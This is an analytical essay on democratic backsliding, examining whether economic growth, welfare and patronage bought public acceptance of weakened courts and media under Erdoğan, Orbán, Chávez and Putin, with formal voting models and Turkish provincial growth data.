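# How growth, welfare and patronage keep public support for governments that remove checks on their power

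## What is exchanged, and between whom

Democratic backsliding happens when those who hold state power weaken the institutions that keep a country democratic. Soldiers used to do much of this through coups, and some elected presidents did it by suspending the constitution overnight. Both methods have become rarer. Five elected leaders seized power overnight in this way in the 1990s, but between 2000 and 2013 it happened in only one democracy, Niger. Leaders now more often weaken institutions slowly and mostly by legal means, while still holding elections. In *The Backsliders*, Stokes counts about two dozen presidents and prime ministers who have attacked their countries' democratic institutions since the start of the century. Unlike generals, these leaders have to keep some public support while they do it.

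Several governments that removed checks on their power kept a great deal of public support. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia all won repeated elections while bringing courts and broadcasters under control. One common explanation is that people accepted this in return for material benefits, either because incomes rose or because pensions, welfare payments, jobs and contracts reached enough of them.

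"Bought" is a loose word for this public support, because every government hopes to win votes by making people better off. It also conflates support for a government with acceptance of what that government does to the courts. A pensioner may vote for the ruling party because of her pension and still dislike its treatment of judges.

### Terms

Checks are the courts, legislatures, regulators, independent media and fair elections that can stop or remove a government. A constitutional court, for example, can strike down a law. In *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies*, the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan sorts checks by whom the government must answer to: voters at elections, other state bodies such as courts and auditors, and the press, universities and civil society in public argument. These categories are useful because a government can keep holding elections while removing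 most of what makes a vote informed or fair.

Executive aggrandizement is the step-by-step weakening of these checks by an elected government, usually by legal means. For example, a government might win a referendum that lets it choose most of the constitutional court's judges. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016), the source of the concept, defines it by the fact that a vote or a freely elected official's decree brings about each change, so the government can present the change as the people's wish. Public support matters so much to this process because it supplies both the majorities and the justification.

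Acquiescence means not resisting the loss of checks, whether from approval, indifference, ignorance or fear of losing benefits. If a television channel critical of the government goes off the air, a viewer who minds but does nothing acquiesces, and so does a neighbour who never notices.

*Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) has the most careful scheme for classifying benefits. It calls a benefit programmatic if the rules for who gets it are public and those rules actually decide who gets it. Mexico's Progresa, which paid cash to mothers in the poorest fifth of households if their children stayed in school and had medical check-ups, met both conditions. An emergency food programme in Argentina did not meet the second, because politicians altered the lists of recipients in 85 of 127 municipalities.

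In clientelism, officials give or withhold a benefit according to the recipient's political support, as when a family loses its food parcel for backing the wrong candidate. In patronage, those in power hand out jobs, contracts and favours to keep people loyal, as when a mayor fills the town's payroll with party activists. Stokes and colleagues use "patronage" only for benefits that go to party members. The wider sense suits Turkey and Hungary better, because the owners of companies friendly to the government matter as much there as activists do.

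### Four governments and the checks they removed

In Turkey, Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the 2002 election. Political rights and civil liberties expanded during its first term as part of Turkey's bid to join the European Union, though a revised penal code in 2004 already exposed journalists to prosecution. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen constitutional court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister make direct appointments to the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. After a failed coup in July 2016, Erdoğan ruled by decree for two years, and a 2017 referendum held under emergency rule replaced the parliamentary system with a strong presidency.

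Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Later that year it narrowed the constitutional court's power to review budget and tax laws, set up a media regulator and chose the regulator's members. In 2011 it passed a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court from eleven judges to fifteen, lowered the retirement age for judges, and rewrote the electoral law with new district boundaries.

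Hugo Chávez was elected president of Venezuela in December 1998. A year later, 72 percent of those voting approved a new constitution that strengthened the presidency, and from 2000 the legislature let him rule by decree several times. His legislative majority enlarged the supreme court from 20 to 32 judges in 2004. In 2007 the government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a large opposition channel. Voters narrowly rejected abolishing presidential term limits that December, but approved it in February 2009. Chávez died in 2013 and Nicolás Maduro succeeded him.

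Putin became Russia's acting president on 31 December 1999 and won the March 2000 election. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, the main independent television network. Putin ended the direct election of regional governors after the Beslan school siege of 2004. Constitutional amendments in 2008 lengthened the presidential term, and amendments in 2020 allowed Putin to run again.

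The four countries do not all fit Bermeo's concept equally well. Russia's 1993 constitution had already given the president great power, so there were fewer checks to remove. Khaitan, summarising other constitutional scholars, places Venezuela among the countries where the assault on democratic institutions was open rather than gradual, whereas Bermeo finds the parallels between Chávez and Erdoğan obvious.

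The order of events also differs, which affects whether benefits can be said to have bought support for removing checks on power. In Turkey, the largest losses of these checks came after years of AKP government, when voters had a record to judge. Hungary and Venezuela adopted new constitutions within about a year of the government's taking office, before most of its benefits had reached anyone. Any support those benefits won was mostly continued acquiescence in losses already under way, so the original consent had to come from something else, even if only promises.

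### Three readings of "purchase"

When a government raises incomes, weakens the courts and wins the next election, voters may have seen that checks on its power were being removed and valued those checks, but judged the benefits to be worth more. Such a knowing trade is a purchase in the literal sense. Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, a formal model of backsliding, show that citizens may "knowingly consent" to erosion when they find the incumbent appealing enough. Material benefits are one possible source of that appeal.

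Voters may instead have overlooked the weakening of the courts, because they had not heard about it, did not see its significance or gave it no weight. In that case, the benefits raised support as they would for any government. Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, looked at the elections that first brought backsliding leaders to power in twelve countries. Only in the Philippines, the United States and Brazil had the winner campaigned on specific promises of systematic antidemocratic action. Hungarians who chose Orbán in 2010 wanted a change of government and got what the political scientist Larry Bartels calls "illiberalism by surprise". Small steps make a loss harder to notice, and Haggard and Kaufman, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, add that they divide and disorient the opposition, which might otherwise warn voters. But this is much better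 evidence about a leader's first victory than about the third, since by 2018 Hungarians had had eight years to notice the changes.

The remaining reading is that benefits make people so dependent on the government that they fear a change of government. In *Why did Turkish democracy collapse?*, Esen and Gumuscu make the fullest case for this reading. They argue that the AKP moved contracts and welfare from earlier beneficiaries to its own supporters in business and among the urban poor, who then feared that the next government would do the same to them. This fear raised what Esen and Gumuscu, following the political theorist Robert Dahl, call the "cost of toleration", which is what the ruling side stands to lose if its opponents win. It also lowered the "cost of suppression", because frightened supporters did not punish the government for repression. Party politicians fed the fear. One AKP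 member of parliament, for example, warned that shopkeepers, merchants and women who cover their hair would suffer if the party lost.

That warning is a difficulty for the argument, because a woman who fears for her right to wear a headscarf at work is afraid of something other than losing a benefit. Standing in the country may have mattered to AKP supporters at least as much as money. In the 2015 survey that Esen and Gumuscu cite, 64 percent of them said that people like them had more say in the country, while 47 percent thought they had gained more materially than other groups over five years.

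There may also have been no exchange. Bermeo notes that many of the Turkish measures reduced the power of military and civilian elites whose own democratic record was poor, and that even critics granted the measures "a democratizing edge". A Turk who voted yes in the 2010 referendum to break those elites' hold on the courts approved of the change itself.

Election results cannot separate these possibilities, since a win is consistent with all of them. The most direct evidence is what voters know. In Turkish polling from 2017, 79 percent of AKP supporters accepted state restrictions on the internet and social media, and 66 percent thought the mass dismissal of civil servants appropriate. These supporters knew about the measures, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that voters overlook the loss of checks. The polling does not establish that they accepted this loss in exchange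 for benefits, because they had lived through a coup attempt the year before and may have thought the measures justified. Some may also have been wary of telling a pollster that they disapproved while the country was under emergency rule.

A researcher can test whether support for the government depends on ignorance by telling a random half of a sample what has happened to the courts. If support falls in that half, some of it depended on people not knowing. If support does not change, people either knew already or do not care. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher can ask respondents to choose between imaginary candidates who differ both in the benefits they offer and in their respect for courts. People who knowingly trade checks for benefits should want a larger benefit in return for a larger loss of checks, while people who give checks no weight should want nothing extra.

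If dependence explains support, loyalty should be strongest among people whose job, contract or food aid an official could take away next month, and weak among those with a legal entitlement. It should also survive an economic slowdown, because a voter who fears losing a public job has a reason to stay loyal as long as the job lasts, unlike one who accepted weaker checks in return for rising income. Esen and Gumuscu accept that a shock severe enough to stop the flow of benefits could break up the coalition, and they see a hint of this in the AKP's losses in the 2019 local elections. The same explanation need not apply to everyone in a country. A contractor may be dependent on the government while a pensioner in the same town has simply never thought about the constitutional court.

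### When delivery becomes purchase

The idea that governments buy support is open to a serious objection. People vote for governments that make their lives better, and a government that wins this way is doing what a democratic government is supposed to do. Calling this buying may only express contempt for voters who care more about heating bills than about judicial appointments.

The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), which concerned a Kentucky candidate who had promised to cut his own salary if elected. The court held that an open promise of material benefit to the public at large was legitimate, and that nobody had ever required citizens to vote "without taint of individual benefit". Stokes and colleagues agree. In *Clientelism and the classification of dominant party systems*, Trantidis (2015) reports that most scholars treat even clientelism as compatible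 with democracy and describe it as a consensual exchange that also thrives where parties compete hard.

So neither the existence of a benefit nor the gratitude of its recipients proves anything. Four features of the exchange are better evidence, though some matter much more than others.

Timing before elections is the easiest sign to observe that aid is being exchanged for votes, but it is also the weakest. Monthly aid from Turkey's network of local social assistance foundations rose from 124 million lira in February 2008 to 317 million in February 2009, just before local elections. But a world recession had begun in between, so need had surely risen too. Governments with independent courts also spend more before elections.

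Targeting is more informative because it can be compared with a rule for who should receive the money. Before the elections of 1990 and 1993, Australia's Labor government gave out grants for sports facilities, supposedly according to community need, but it published no measure of need. A later study confirmed that the grants favoured the party's electoral interests. This was unfair to other districts, but a resident could use the new stadium and vote against Labor without losing anything.

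When a benefit depends on how people vote, they can no longer vote as they like without risking it. Stokes and colleagues explain why even a small benefit of this kind can have a large effect. One vote almost never decides an election, so a person gains nothing personally by voting for the better health policy, but may lose a bag of rice by voting for the wrong party. The rice can therefore outweigh a strong preference about health policy. Parties find poor voters cheapest to influence in this way, so poor voters' views on policy are the ones that stop affecting the result.

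The last feature, whether voters can still reverse the deal, concerns what the government receives, and it matters most. In an ordinary election, voters grant a term of office and can refuse the next one. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) defines backsliding as a process in which the government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. Voters who go along with this, for whatever reason, give up some of their own power to reverse their choice and some of other people's power to remove the government, including that of citizens who voted against it and received nothing. The objection from democracy is weak here because it relies on voters being able to judge the government again. Trantidis draws a similar line for clientelism, which becomes authoritarian when a single party monopolises the benefits, punishes dissent, and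 leaves people no way to escape its rewards and penalties.

How easily voters can undo the arrangement is a matter of degree. When the AKP lost Istanbul in March 2019, it refused to concede and obtained a rerun, which the opposition won by ten points. The government then moved to restrict the money available to opposition mayors and replaced 24 elected pro-Kurdish mayors with its own appointees. Voters could still undo the arrangement, but with much more difficulty than in 2002.

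These features need not appear together. A food parcel given only in return for a vote is clientelism, even in a country whose courts are safe. A pension rise that goes by law to every pensioner is ordinary delivery if the next election is fair, however cynical its timing. The same rise is harder to interpret when the government is also tilting the next election. No official can take the increase away from one disloyal pensioner, so dependence probably does not explain her vote unless she believes the opposition would abolish the increase for everyone. Otherwise, she has either decided that the increase is worth the loss of checks or not taken that loss into account.

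## Why a voter might accept fewer checks in return for material gains

Majorities in several Latin American countries have voted to remove checks on their presidents. In September 2008, 64 percent of Ecuadorian voters approved a constitution that let President Rafael Correa dissolve the legislature. Four months later, 61 percent of Bolivians approved one that greatly strengthened President Evo Morales. These results are surprising because voters who want more from the state would seem to have good reason to keep checks, since a legislature that watches the budget leaves the president less to steal.

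### How checks can make a president cheap to bribe

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) explains voters' support for removing checks without assuming that they are mistaken. Its model has a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislator. Taxes pay for transfers to the poor and for "rents", the money that politicians keep for themselves. Politicians want rents but also care about the income group they come from, and the poor majority elects politicians from its own group.

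Voters first decide in a referendum whether to have checks, then elect the president and the legislator. Everyone then learns whether the rich have organised. If so, the rich can offer bribes in return for less redistribution. Finally, the politicians set taxes, transfers and rents.

Without checks, the president controls the whole budget. He taxes as heavily as he can, keeps the rents he wants and gives the rest to the poor. The rich gain nothing by bribing him, because he already has the budget he prefers, and a bribe large enough to change it would cost them at least as much as it saved.

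With checks, the legislator can redirect any rents the president sets aside for himself. The president therefore sets none aside and the poor receive everything, which is the best outcome they can get. But a president without rents values even a small bribe highly. If the rich organise, they can bribe him cheaply, and the transfer to the poor shrinks or disappears.

As an invented example, suppose a transfer is worth 10 to a poor voter, but under checks there is a 50 percent chance that the rich will bribe the president to cancel it. The transfer is then worth 5 to her on average. Without checks, the transfer is safe from bribery but the president's rents cost her 3, which leaves her with 7, so she votes to drop the checks. If the rents cost her 6 instead, dropping the checks would leave her with only 4, and she would vote to keep them.

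When politicians care enough about rents, poor voters drop checks if the probability of bribery exceeds the share of tax revenue that an unchecked president would keep. In the example, the voter compares 50 percent with 30 percent in the first case and with 60 percent in the second.

The same rule implies that people should be most willing to give up checks on the president where the courts are already weak. If judges catch and prevent half of all bribes, the chance of losing the transfer falls to 25 percent. Checks are then worth 7.5 to the voter, and she keeps them even when rents are only 3. The rule also implies that the rich gain from organising better only until the poor decide to remove checks, after which the rich lose their influence altogether.

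Acemoglu and colleagues also expect voters to give up checks more readily where the state can raise more revenue, for instance from natural resources. Some versions of their model predict the same where incomes are more unequal. In *Susan Stokes on Democratic Backsliders* (2025), a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, Stokes reports that more unequal countries run a greater risk of backsliding, and that inequality predicts it more consistently than national wealth does. This fits the model, but inequality could instead raise the risk by making people angry with the established parties.

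The case histories have the same weakness. In Ecuador, Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 on a promise of redistribution, cut spending instead, and lost office within a year after street protests. Correa, who came to power a decade later, told the legislature that his government was not for sale. Ecuadorians had reason to fear that the rich would capture another president. But Acemoglu and colleagues concede that no president they studied argued that checks make a president cheaper to buy. A voter who merely wanted to punish the old parties would also have voted the same way.

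The voter in the model removes checks to protect the transfer, rather than giving them up in exchange for it, and she pays for this protection through the president's rents.

The model assumes that voters know how likely bribery is and how much an unchecked president will take. Both assumptions are doubtful, because bribes are secret and politicians hide what they steal. After the vote, it also becomes harder for voters to correct their estimate of how much the president takes, since a president who controls the auditors and the press can conceal it.

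### How partisanship lowers the price

Acemoglu and colleagues leave out any dislike of attacks on the courts as such. A simple voting rule puts it back in. A voter backs the incumbent if

economic gain + partisan closeness > weight put on the violation.

The economic gain is how much better off the voter expects to be under the incumbent than under the challenger. Partisan closeness is how much she prefers the incumbent's party for other reasons, and it is negative if she prefers the opposition.

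Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter gives the violation a weight of 8. She votes for the incumbent if her partisan closeness and her economic gain add up to more than 8. If her closeness is 2, she needs a gain of more than 6, which falls to more than 3 if her closeness is 5. If it is 9, she votes for the incumbent even if it makes her slightly poorer. An opposition supporter with a closeness of −4 would need a gain of more than 12.

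The rule simplifies a model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, which is described in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field. In Svolik's model, closeness means agreement on policy, and voters' dislike of electoral manipulation grows with the square of its size. A violation half as large therefore bothers them only a quarter as much. Halving the violation in the example above would reduce its weight from 8 to 2, and the voter with a closeness of 2 would accept it for any gain at all. This gives a government a reason to proceed in small steps, provided that voters judge each step separately.

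A government that hands out benefits while attacking the courts can therefore keep its supporters' votes for reasons other than the benefits. Its strongest supporters would have stayed anyway, because punishing the government means helping a party they detest. Benefits matter most for voters with weaker loyalties. To find out how many of these voters there are, researchers have to estimate how much weight people give to benefits, party and checks on power, as experiments with hypothetical candidates try to do.

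Svolik divides voters into those who recognise manipulation and object to it, and those who do neither and are won over by it. Real voters are harder to sort because partisanship affects what they regard as a violation. If AKP supporters accepted the mass dismissals partly out of loyalty, for example, that loyalty both gave them a reason to tolerate the dismissals and made the dismissals seem less serious. They would then have needed a smaller material gain to accept them than if loyalty had only given them a reason to tolerate them.

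### Benefits that stop and checks that stay lost

A pension bonus lasts only until the government changes the budget, while a judge can stay for many years. When Chávez's majority enlarged Venezuela's supreme court in 2004, five judges resigned in protest, and he was able to nominate seventeen new ones. A fall in the oil price could end the spending that had won him votes but would leave those judges in place.

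The bribery model cannot capture this difference because it covers a single term. The president never faces another election, so he cannot use his new freedom to rig one. If a second term is added to the example, a voter who keeps checks can expect 5 in each term, or 10 in total. If she drops them, she gets 7 in the first term. In the second, she gets 7 again, or nothing if the president has made himself impossible to remove and keeps everything.

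Dropping checks is still worth it to her if she thinks the chance of that bad outcome is below about 57 percent. If she looks many terms ahead and expects the bad outcome to last, the limit falls towards 29 percent. If she thinks only about the current term, the risk does not affect her choice. A family that cannot pay this winter's heating bill may have good reason to think that way.

Scholars disagree about how permanent the loss of checks is. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy* that draws on evidence from 1920 to 2019, concludes that backsliding has been followed by democratic survival more often than by breakdown, and attributes much of this to economic development. A voter in a fairly rich country might therefore reasonably consider the risk low. But a democracy can survive with a captured court, so this evidence probably understates how often people lose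 particular checks for a long time. Kaufman (2024), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, notes that scholars have written less about what makes democracies resilient than about what makes them backslide.

Voters who give up checks in return for material gains cannot rely on the government's promise to continue those gains. Paine's work on why autocrats share power describes a ruler who wants to buy off a temporary threat with higher public wages or subsidies. The ruler cannot commit to paying once the threat has passed, so opponents who can seldom threaten him reject temporary payments. Voters have a similar difficulty because the threat of losing the next election obliges the government to keep paying them, and accepting fewer checks weakens that threat.

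Luo and Przeworski explain why citizens might accept fewer checks on the government. In their model, people value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad government with a better one. In each period, the incumbent can tilt the electoral system a little further, which raises his chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes. A new challenger also appears each period, and whether that challenger is better or worse than the incumbent is random.

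When an incumbent tilts the system in his favor but the challenger is worse, voting the incumbent out means accepting a worse government now to keep the ability to choose a better one later. Voters who already like the incumbent a great deal, or who doubt that a better challenger will ever appear, place little value on that ability, so they keep supporting him as he becomes harder to remove.

Material benefits can be part of what makes an incumbent appealing in this way, but their effect depends on his advantage over likely challengers. If an opposition party credibly promises to keep the same pensions, voters have less reason to accept fewer checks in return for them. Backsliding can also occur when benefits win no consent from voters. An incumbent who is so unpopular that he expects to lose whatever he does tilts the system because he has no other way to stay in power, and voters oppose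 him throughout.

Luo and Przeworski find that democracy is safe between these extremes, when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Even then, citizens have to let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. Refusing incumbents every small advantage is not the best way to defend democracy in their model, so it is hard to say when accepting these advantages becomes a mistake.

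The model probably understates what voters risk. It assumes that the incumbent's appeal stays the same however secure he becomes, so voters lose the chance of a better successor but never face a leader who stops delivering once they cannot remove him. It also assumes that voters notice each change and foresee its effect on later elections, which is a lot to expect. In 2010, a Hungarian voter would have had to work out how a new media regulator might affect the 2018 election.

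In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato (2021) base their explanation more on voters' psychology than on their foresight. They assume that people judge a leader partly by comparing what he does with what they expected. When a leader attacks a court or a president, voters fear he will do serious damage. If he then partly retreats, they feel relieved and may like him better than before, even though some of the damage remains.

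Suppose a voter expects to lose 8 from the attack, but the leader retreats and she ends up only 4 worse off than if the leader had done nothing. Her loss is 4 smaller than she had feared. If relief counts one and a half times as much as loss, it is worth 6 to her, which outweighs her loss by 2 in the leader's favor.

Grillo and Prato's main example is Matteo Salvini, the leader of Italy's Lega party, who defied the country's president in 2018 over the choice of a finance minister. The job went to a less controversial candidate, but Salvini's approval rating rose by nine percentage points during the clash. Many things could have caused that rise, including agreement with his views on Europe, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish it.

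In this model the government doesn't pay voters, so the model competes with the idea that governments buy support. A government can gain support by weakening checks even among people who dislike what it is doing and receive nothing in return. Unlike under the simple voting rule, polarization makes attacks on democratic norms less frequent, because fewer people change their minds about a leader, but more severe when they happen.

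Grillo and Prato assume that voters do not know the leader's real aims, but do notice the first attack and form expectations that are right on average. The assumption that voters notice is the weakest. The mechanism suits a loud public quarrel like Salvini's, but a technical change to how judges are appointed may alarm nobody, so voters would have nothing to feel relieved about.

The model does not include this, but if people judged their incomes in the same way, the mismatch between benefits and checks would become worse for the government too. A pension rise that felt generous in its first year would soon be what people expected. The government would then need further rises to win the same gratitude, and would lose support if it stopped.

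### When the alternative is revolt

Voters in these models can still hope to remove the government at an election. Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, study countries where voters have less hope of doing so. Their sample excludes full democracies but includes states that hold contested elections without securely protecting political rights. In an "authoritarian bargain", citizens tacitly give up political influence in exchange for public spending.

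In one model, a ruler has revenue and two ways to prevent an uprising. He can give citizens money, or he can move policy closer to what they want by letting them take part in politics. Citizens accept his offer if it is at least as good as what they could expect from an uprising. If the uprising succeeds, they take all the revenue and choose their own policy, and if it fails, they get neither money nor influence. The ruler therefore offers just enough to keep them from revolting.

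A ruler with more revenue pays more, partly because a richer state is a bigger prize for rebels and partly because each unit of money matters less to him. In theory, more revenue could either expand or reduce political rights. If an uprising is more likely to succeed, both payments and rights should increase.

Desai and colleagues tested these predictions on about 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. Governments with more non-tax revenue, such as income from state companies, spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights, as a bargain would imply. Doubling non-tax revenue was associated with an estimated 15 percent or so more welfare spending, but a fall in political rights of only about 1 percent of the full scale. Among the most democratic states, there was no significant link between this revenue and the level of democracy.

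The evidence suggests that citizens who have lost their political rights are more at risk of losing benefits because the government runs out of money than because it no longer needs to pay. In the model, a strong army lowers the odds of a successful revolt, so the ruler can pay less. In the data, however, governments with higher military spending spent more on welfare, though they allowed fewer rights. Unstable governments, which should have spent more according to the model, spent less, perhaps because they could not afford more.

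The study measures spending and rights, not what people thought of them, so even a perfect fit would not show whether people approved of the exchange or merely saw no safe way to refuse it. The model also assumes that citizens all want the same policy and know their chances of overthrowing the ruler. The second assumption is especially doubtful under repression because, as Desai and colleagues point out, people planning to rebel may pretend to support the government, which makes it hard for others to judge how many would join a rebellion.

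## Rising incomes in Turkey and Russia in the 2000s

Erdoğan and Putin both took office soon after an economic collapse and then governed through years of fast growth. Unlike the welfare spending that Desai and colleagues studied, this growth was not handed out by officials, so dependence on officials is unlikely to explain the support these leaders gained from it. The same is true of a pension rise that goes by law to every pensioner.

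### Why growth wins votes

Economic voting means rewarding or punishing a government at the polls for the state of the economy. Voters may treat growth as evidence of competence, since they cannot watch ministers at work but can see whether prices are stable and firms are hiring. A voter who reasons this way should look at the whole country's economy, even if her own pay has not changed, and give the government no credit for growth it did not cause.

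Other voters may reward the government for their own gains. If so, their support would depend on what happened to their own wages or pensions, whatever caused the change, and someone who lost a job during a boom would probably turn against the government.

People who have lived through an economic collapse may also compare the present with that collapse rather than with last year, so their support can last after growth stops, as long as the crisis does not return. The memory may make checks on power seem less valuable too. If parties quarrelled in parliament while the currency fell, a president whom nobody can block may look like protection against another crisis. Both effects should weaken as people too young to remember the crisis start to vote.

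Neither leader deserved full credit for his country's recovery. Turkey's previous government had adopted a stabilisation programme with the International Monetary Fund in 2001, and the AKP largely kept to it. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the political scientist Daniel Treisman attributed Russia's recovery to outside factors and to reforms made under Putin's predecessor, Boris Yeltsin. *Questioning Putin's Popularity* (2018) adds that the sharp fall in the rouble in 1998 helped start the recovery, and that energy then drove most of the growth. Yet in research cited by De Vogel (2013) in *From Economic Crisis to Political Crisis*, Russians named economic development as the greatest achievement of Putin's first two terms, followed by higher living standards.

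### Turkey's growth and the loss of checks

In February 2001 a banking crisis forced Turkey to float the lira, which lost about half its value within the year. The economy shrank by almost 6 percent and inflation passed 50 percent. In the November 2002 election, none of the three governing parties kept a seat in parliament. The AKP, which was little more than a year old, won an absolute majority of seats with 34 percent of the vote.

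Turkey's economy then grew by about 7 percent a year until 2007. Inflation fell below 10 percent in 2004, and poverty roughly halved within a decade. The economy shrank by nearly 5 percent in 2009 because of the world recession, but grew by more than 8 percent in 2010. Esen and Gumuscu agree that lower unemployment and poverty expanded the ruling party's electoral base.

The table shows these years alongside the changes in Turkey's political system. Income is in current dollars and rounded. The vote shares come from *National elections, sub-national growth*, Luca's study of Turkey's provinces. The last figures are the combined scores for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year.

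| Year | Income per head | AKP vote | Freedom score (of 100) | Political event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $3,600 | 34% | 53 | AKP wins its first election |
| 2007 | $9,700 | 47% | 66 | AKP wins again after a clash with the army |
| 2010 | $10,600 | | 63 | 58% approve changes to the courts in a referendum |
| 2011 | $11,300 | 50% | 63 | AKP wins a third term |
| 2013 | $12,500 | | 60 | Police suppress the Gezi Park protests |
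| 2015 | $11,000 | 41% in June, 49.5% in November | 53 | AKP loses its majority, then regains it |
| 2016 | $10,900 | | 38 | Coup attempt, followed by rule by decree |
| 2017 | $10,600 | | 32 | 51% approve a strong presidency in a referendum |

The dollar figures exaggerate the boom because the lira was strong, and the fall that followed because it weakened. Adjusted for inflation, income per head rose by about half, or a little more, between 2002 and 2013. Growth slowed after 2011, but it is hard to say by how much, because Turkey's statistics office later raised its 2012 figure from about 2 percent to nearly 5 percent.

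Freedom House rated Turkey freer in 2013, after most of the growth had happened, than when the AKP took office. For the first five years of AKP rule, voters gained both income and rights, so they did not have to give up one for the other. Esen and Gumuscu date the AKP's violations of civil liberties from its second term, between 2007 and 2011, when the government targeted Kurdish nationalists, leftists and hardline secularists. Most AKP voters belonged to none of these groups. Repression reached the mainstream opposition parties and ordinary protesters only after 2010.

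Freedom House scores probably understate the early damage to checks on power. Turkey's score was 63 the year before the 2010 referendum and stayed there through the year after it, even though the vote let the president name most of the constitutional court. Freedom House mostly rates what people can do, and a friendly court may take years to affect that.

The 2010 referendum is therefore the best Turkish candidate for a case in which voters accepted weaker checks on the government in return for higher incomes, since they approved a lasting loss of checks during a strong recovery. But they had to accept or reject 26 amendments together, including ones that opened the way to prosecuting the leaders of the 1980 coup and gave civil servants the right to bargain collectively. People who voted yes to get those changes were not giving up the constitutional court's independence in return for higher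 incomes.

A trade for higher incomes explains the later losses less well. Turkey's score fell by 34 points between 2007 and 2017, and 21 of those points went in the last two years. Voters were getting less in return for these larger losses, since growth was slower than in the party's early years and their incomes in dollars fell.

Growth seems to have given the AKP the means to remove checks later. The party's share of the vote rose from 34 to 50 percent in nine years, and it used its majorities to fill the courts, the civil service and much of the media with people friendly to it. Someone who voted for the AKP in 2007 because inflation had fallen may have had no view on rule by decree in 2016.

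The slowdown may also have given the government a motive to remove checks on its power. In June 2015 the ruling party's vote fell to 41 percent and it lost its majority. Esen and Gumuscu date the final breakdown of democracy to this point, when the party refused to step down and called a new election for November. It gained almost nine points in those five months. Incomes cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the gain, but the ceasefire with the Kurdish militant group PKK had collapsed in July and bombings had killed well over a hundred people. Other scholars whom Esen and Gumuscu discuss think the party's fears began much earlier. In 2007 the army publicly demanded a secular president, and a year later prosecutors tried to have the party closed. At that time the party had little economic reason to worry about votes.

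Support for removing checks was seven points lower in the 2017 referendum than in 2010, even though in 2017 the country was under emergency rule and the government controlled most broadcasting. The drop is consistent with a weaker economy making voters less willing to approve such changes, but this compares only two votes, on different questions. In 2017 the AKP also campaigned on the memory of crisis, promising that a strong president would spare Turkey the weak coalitions of the years before 2002.

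### Contested provinces grew faster

A government can steer growth towards particular places, even though it cannot keep a national boom from individual opponents. Luca looked for signs of such steering in Turkey's 81 provinces between 2004 and 2016, relating each province's yearly growth in output per head to the AKP's share of the vote there two years earlier. The two-year gap leaves time for the government to change its budget and for the money to have an effect. Luca compared each province with itself over time and removed the fluctuations that all provinces shared.

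Growth also wins votes, so a link between a province's growth and its vote for the AKP could run in either direction. Luca therefore replaced the actual vote with a predicted one, based only on the province's result in 2002 and the national change since then. For example, the AKP's national vote rose from 34 to 47 percent between 2002 and 2007, an increase of a little over a third, so a province that gave the party 30 percent in 2002 would have a predicted vote of about 41 percent in 2007. A local boom after 2002 could raise this prediction only through the province's tiny share of the national vote.

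Provinces where the AKP's vote was just below its national average grew almost 3 percentage points a year faster than those where its vote was very low or very high. The government seems to have neglected provinces it had no chance of winning and, to a lesser degree, those it was sure to win. In 2012 a member of parliament from Kütahya complained that the state had "forgotten" the province, even though Kütahya had given the AKP more than 60 percent of its votes in two elections running.

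The vote's effect on growth was largest in election years, faded mid-term and rose again before the next election. Luca found no such cycle in the strongholds of the CHP, the main secular opposition party. Most of the extra growth came from spending on public employees and social security, and from permits for new buildings. The government also directed public investment and subsidies for firms according to the vote, but these had no clear effect on growth once Luca accounted for the spending and permits. Luca suspects that some of this money rewarded friendly businesses without doing much for the local economy.

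These results depend on the assumption that provinces with middling support for the AKP in 2002 were not about to grow faster for some other reason. Luca found no link between support in 2002 and growth before that year, which supports this assumption, but the building boom of the 2000s could still have happened to suit the same provinces. An earlier study by Luca, which used older data, found no significant effect of politics on provincial growth.

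If the newer result is right, the AKP spent most where votes were in doubt, which is where benefits should matter most. But Luca measured how votes affected growth, so the study doesn't show how residents responded to that growth. A builder in a contested province could take the work and still vote for the CHP. A new public employee or a family on the AKP's social assistance had more to lose by doing so.

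### Russia's boom and the steps that went with it

Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998, and the rouble lost about two thirds of its value by the end of the year. In the talk for the Carnegie Endowment, Treisman said the crisis destroyed what was left of Yeltsin's popularity and brought Putin to power. According to official figures, average income after inflation and taxes was about two and a half times as high in 2008 as in 1999. De Vogel writes that incomes rose by 250 percent, but that seems to be the 2008 level as a percentage of the 1999 level, not the increase.

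Russia's government removed checks on its power throughout the boom. After Gazprom took over NTV in 2001, many of the channel's journalists moved to a smaller one, TV-6. The authorities took TV-6 off the air in January 2002 and closed its successor, TVS, in June 2003, which left no large national channel outside the control of the state or its allies. Elections for regional governors ended in late 2004. *Elections in Russia, 1991–2008* (Treisman, 2009) explains that the rules for electing parliament also changed in 2007. Russians could no longer elect half its members from local districts, and a party now needed 7 percent of the vote to win seats, up from 5.

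In Russia, unlike in Turkey, incomes rose while the main checks on power were being lost, which makes it more plausible that income gains led the public to accept those losses. The loss of NTV is an exception, because it came when average real income was still below its level before the 1998 crisis, and most of the gains that supposedly won acceptance came later.

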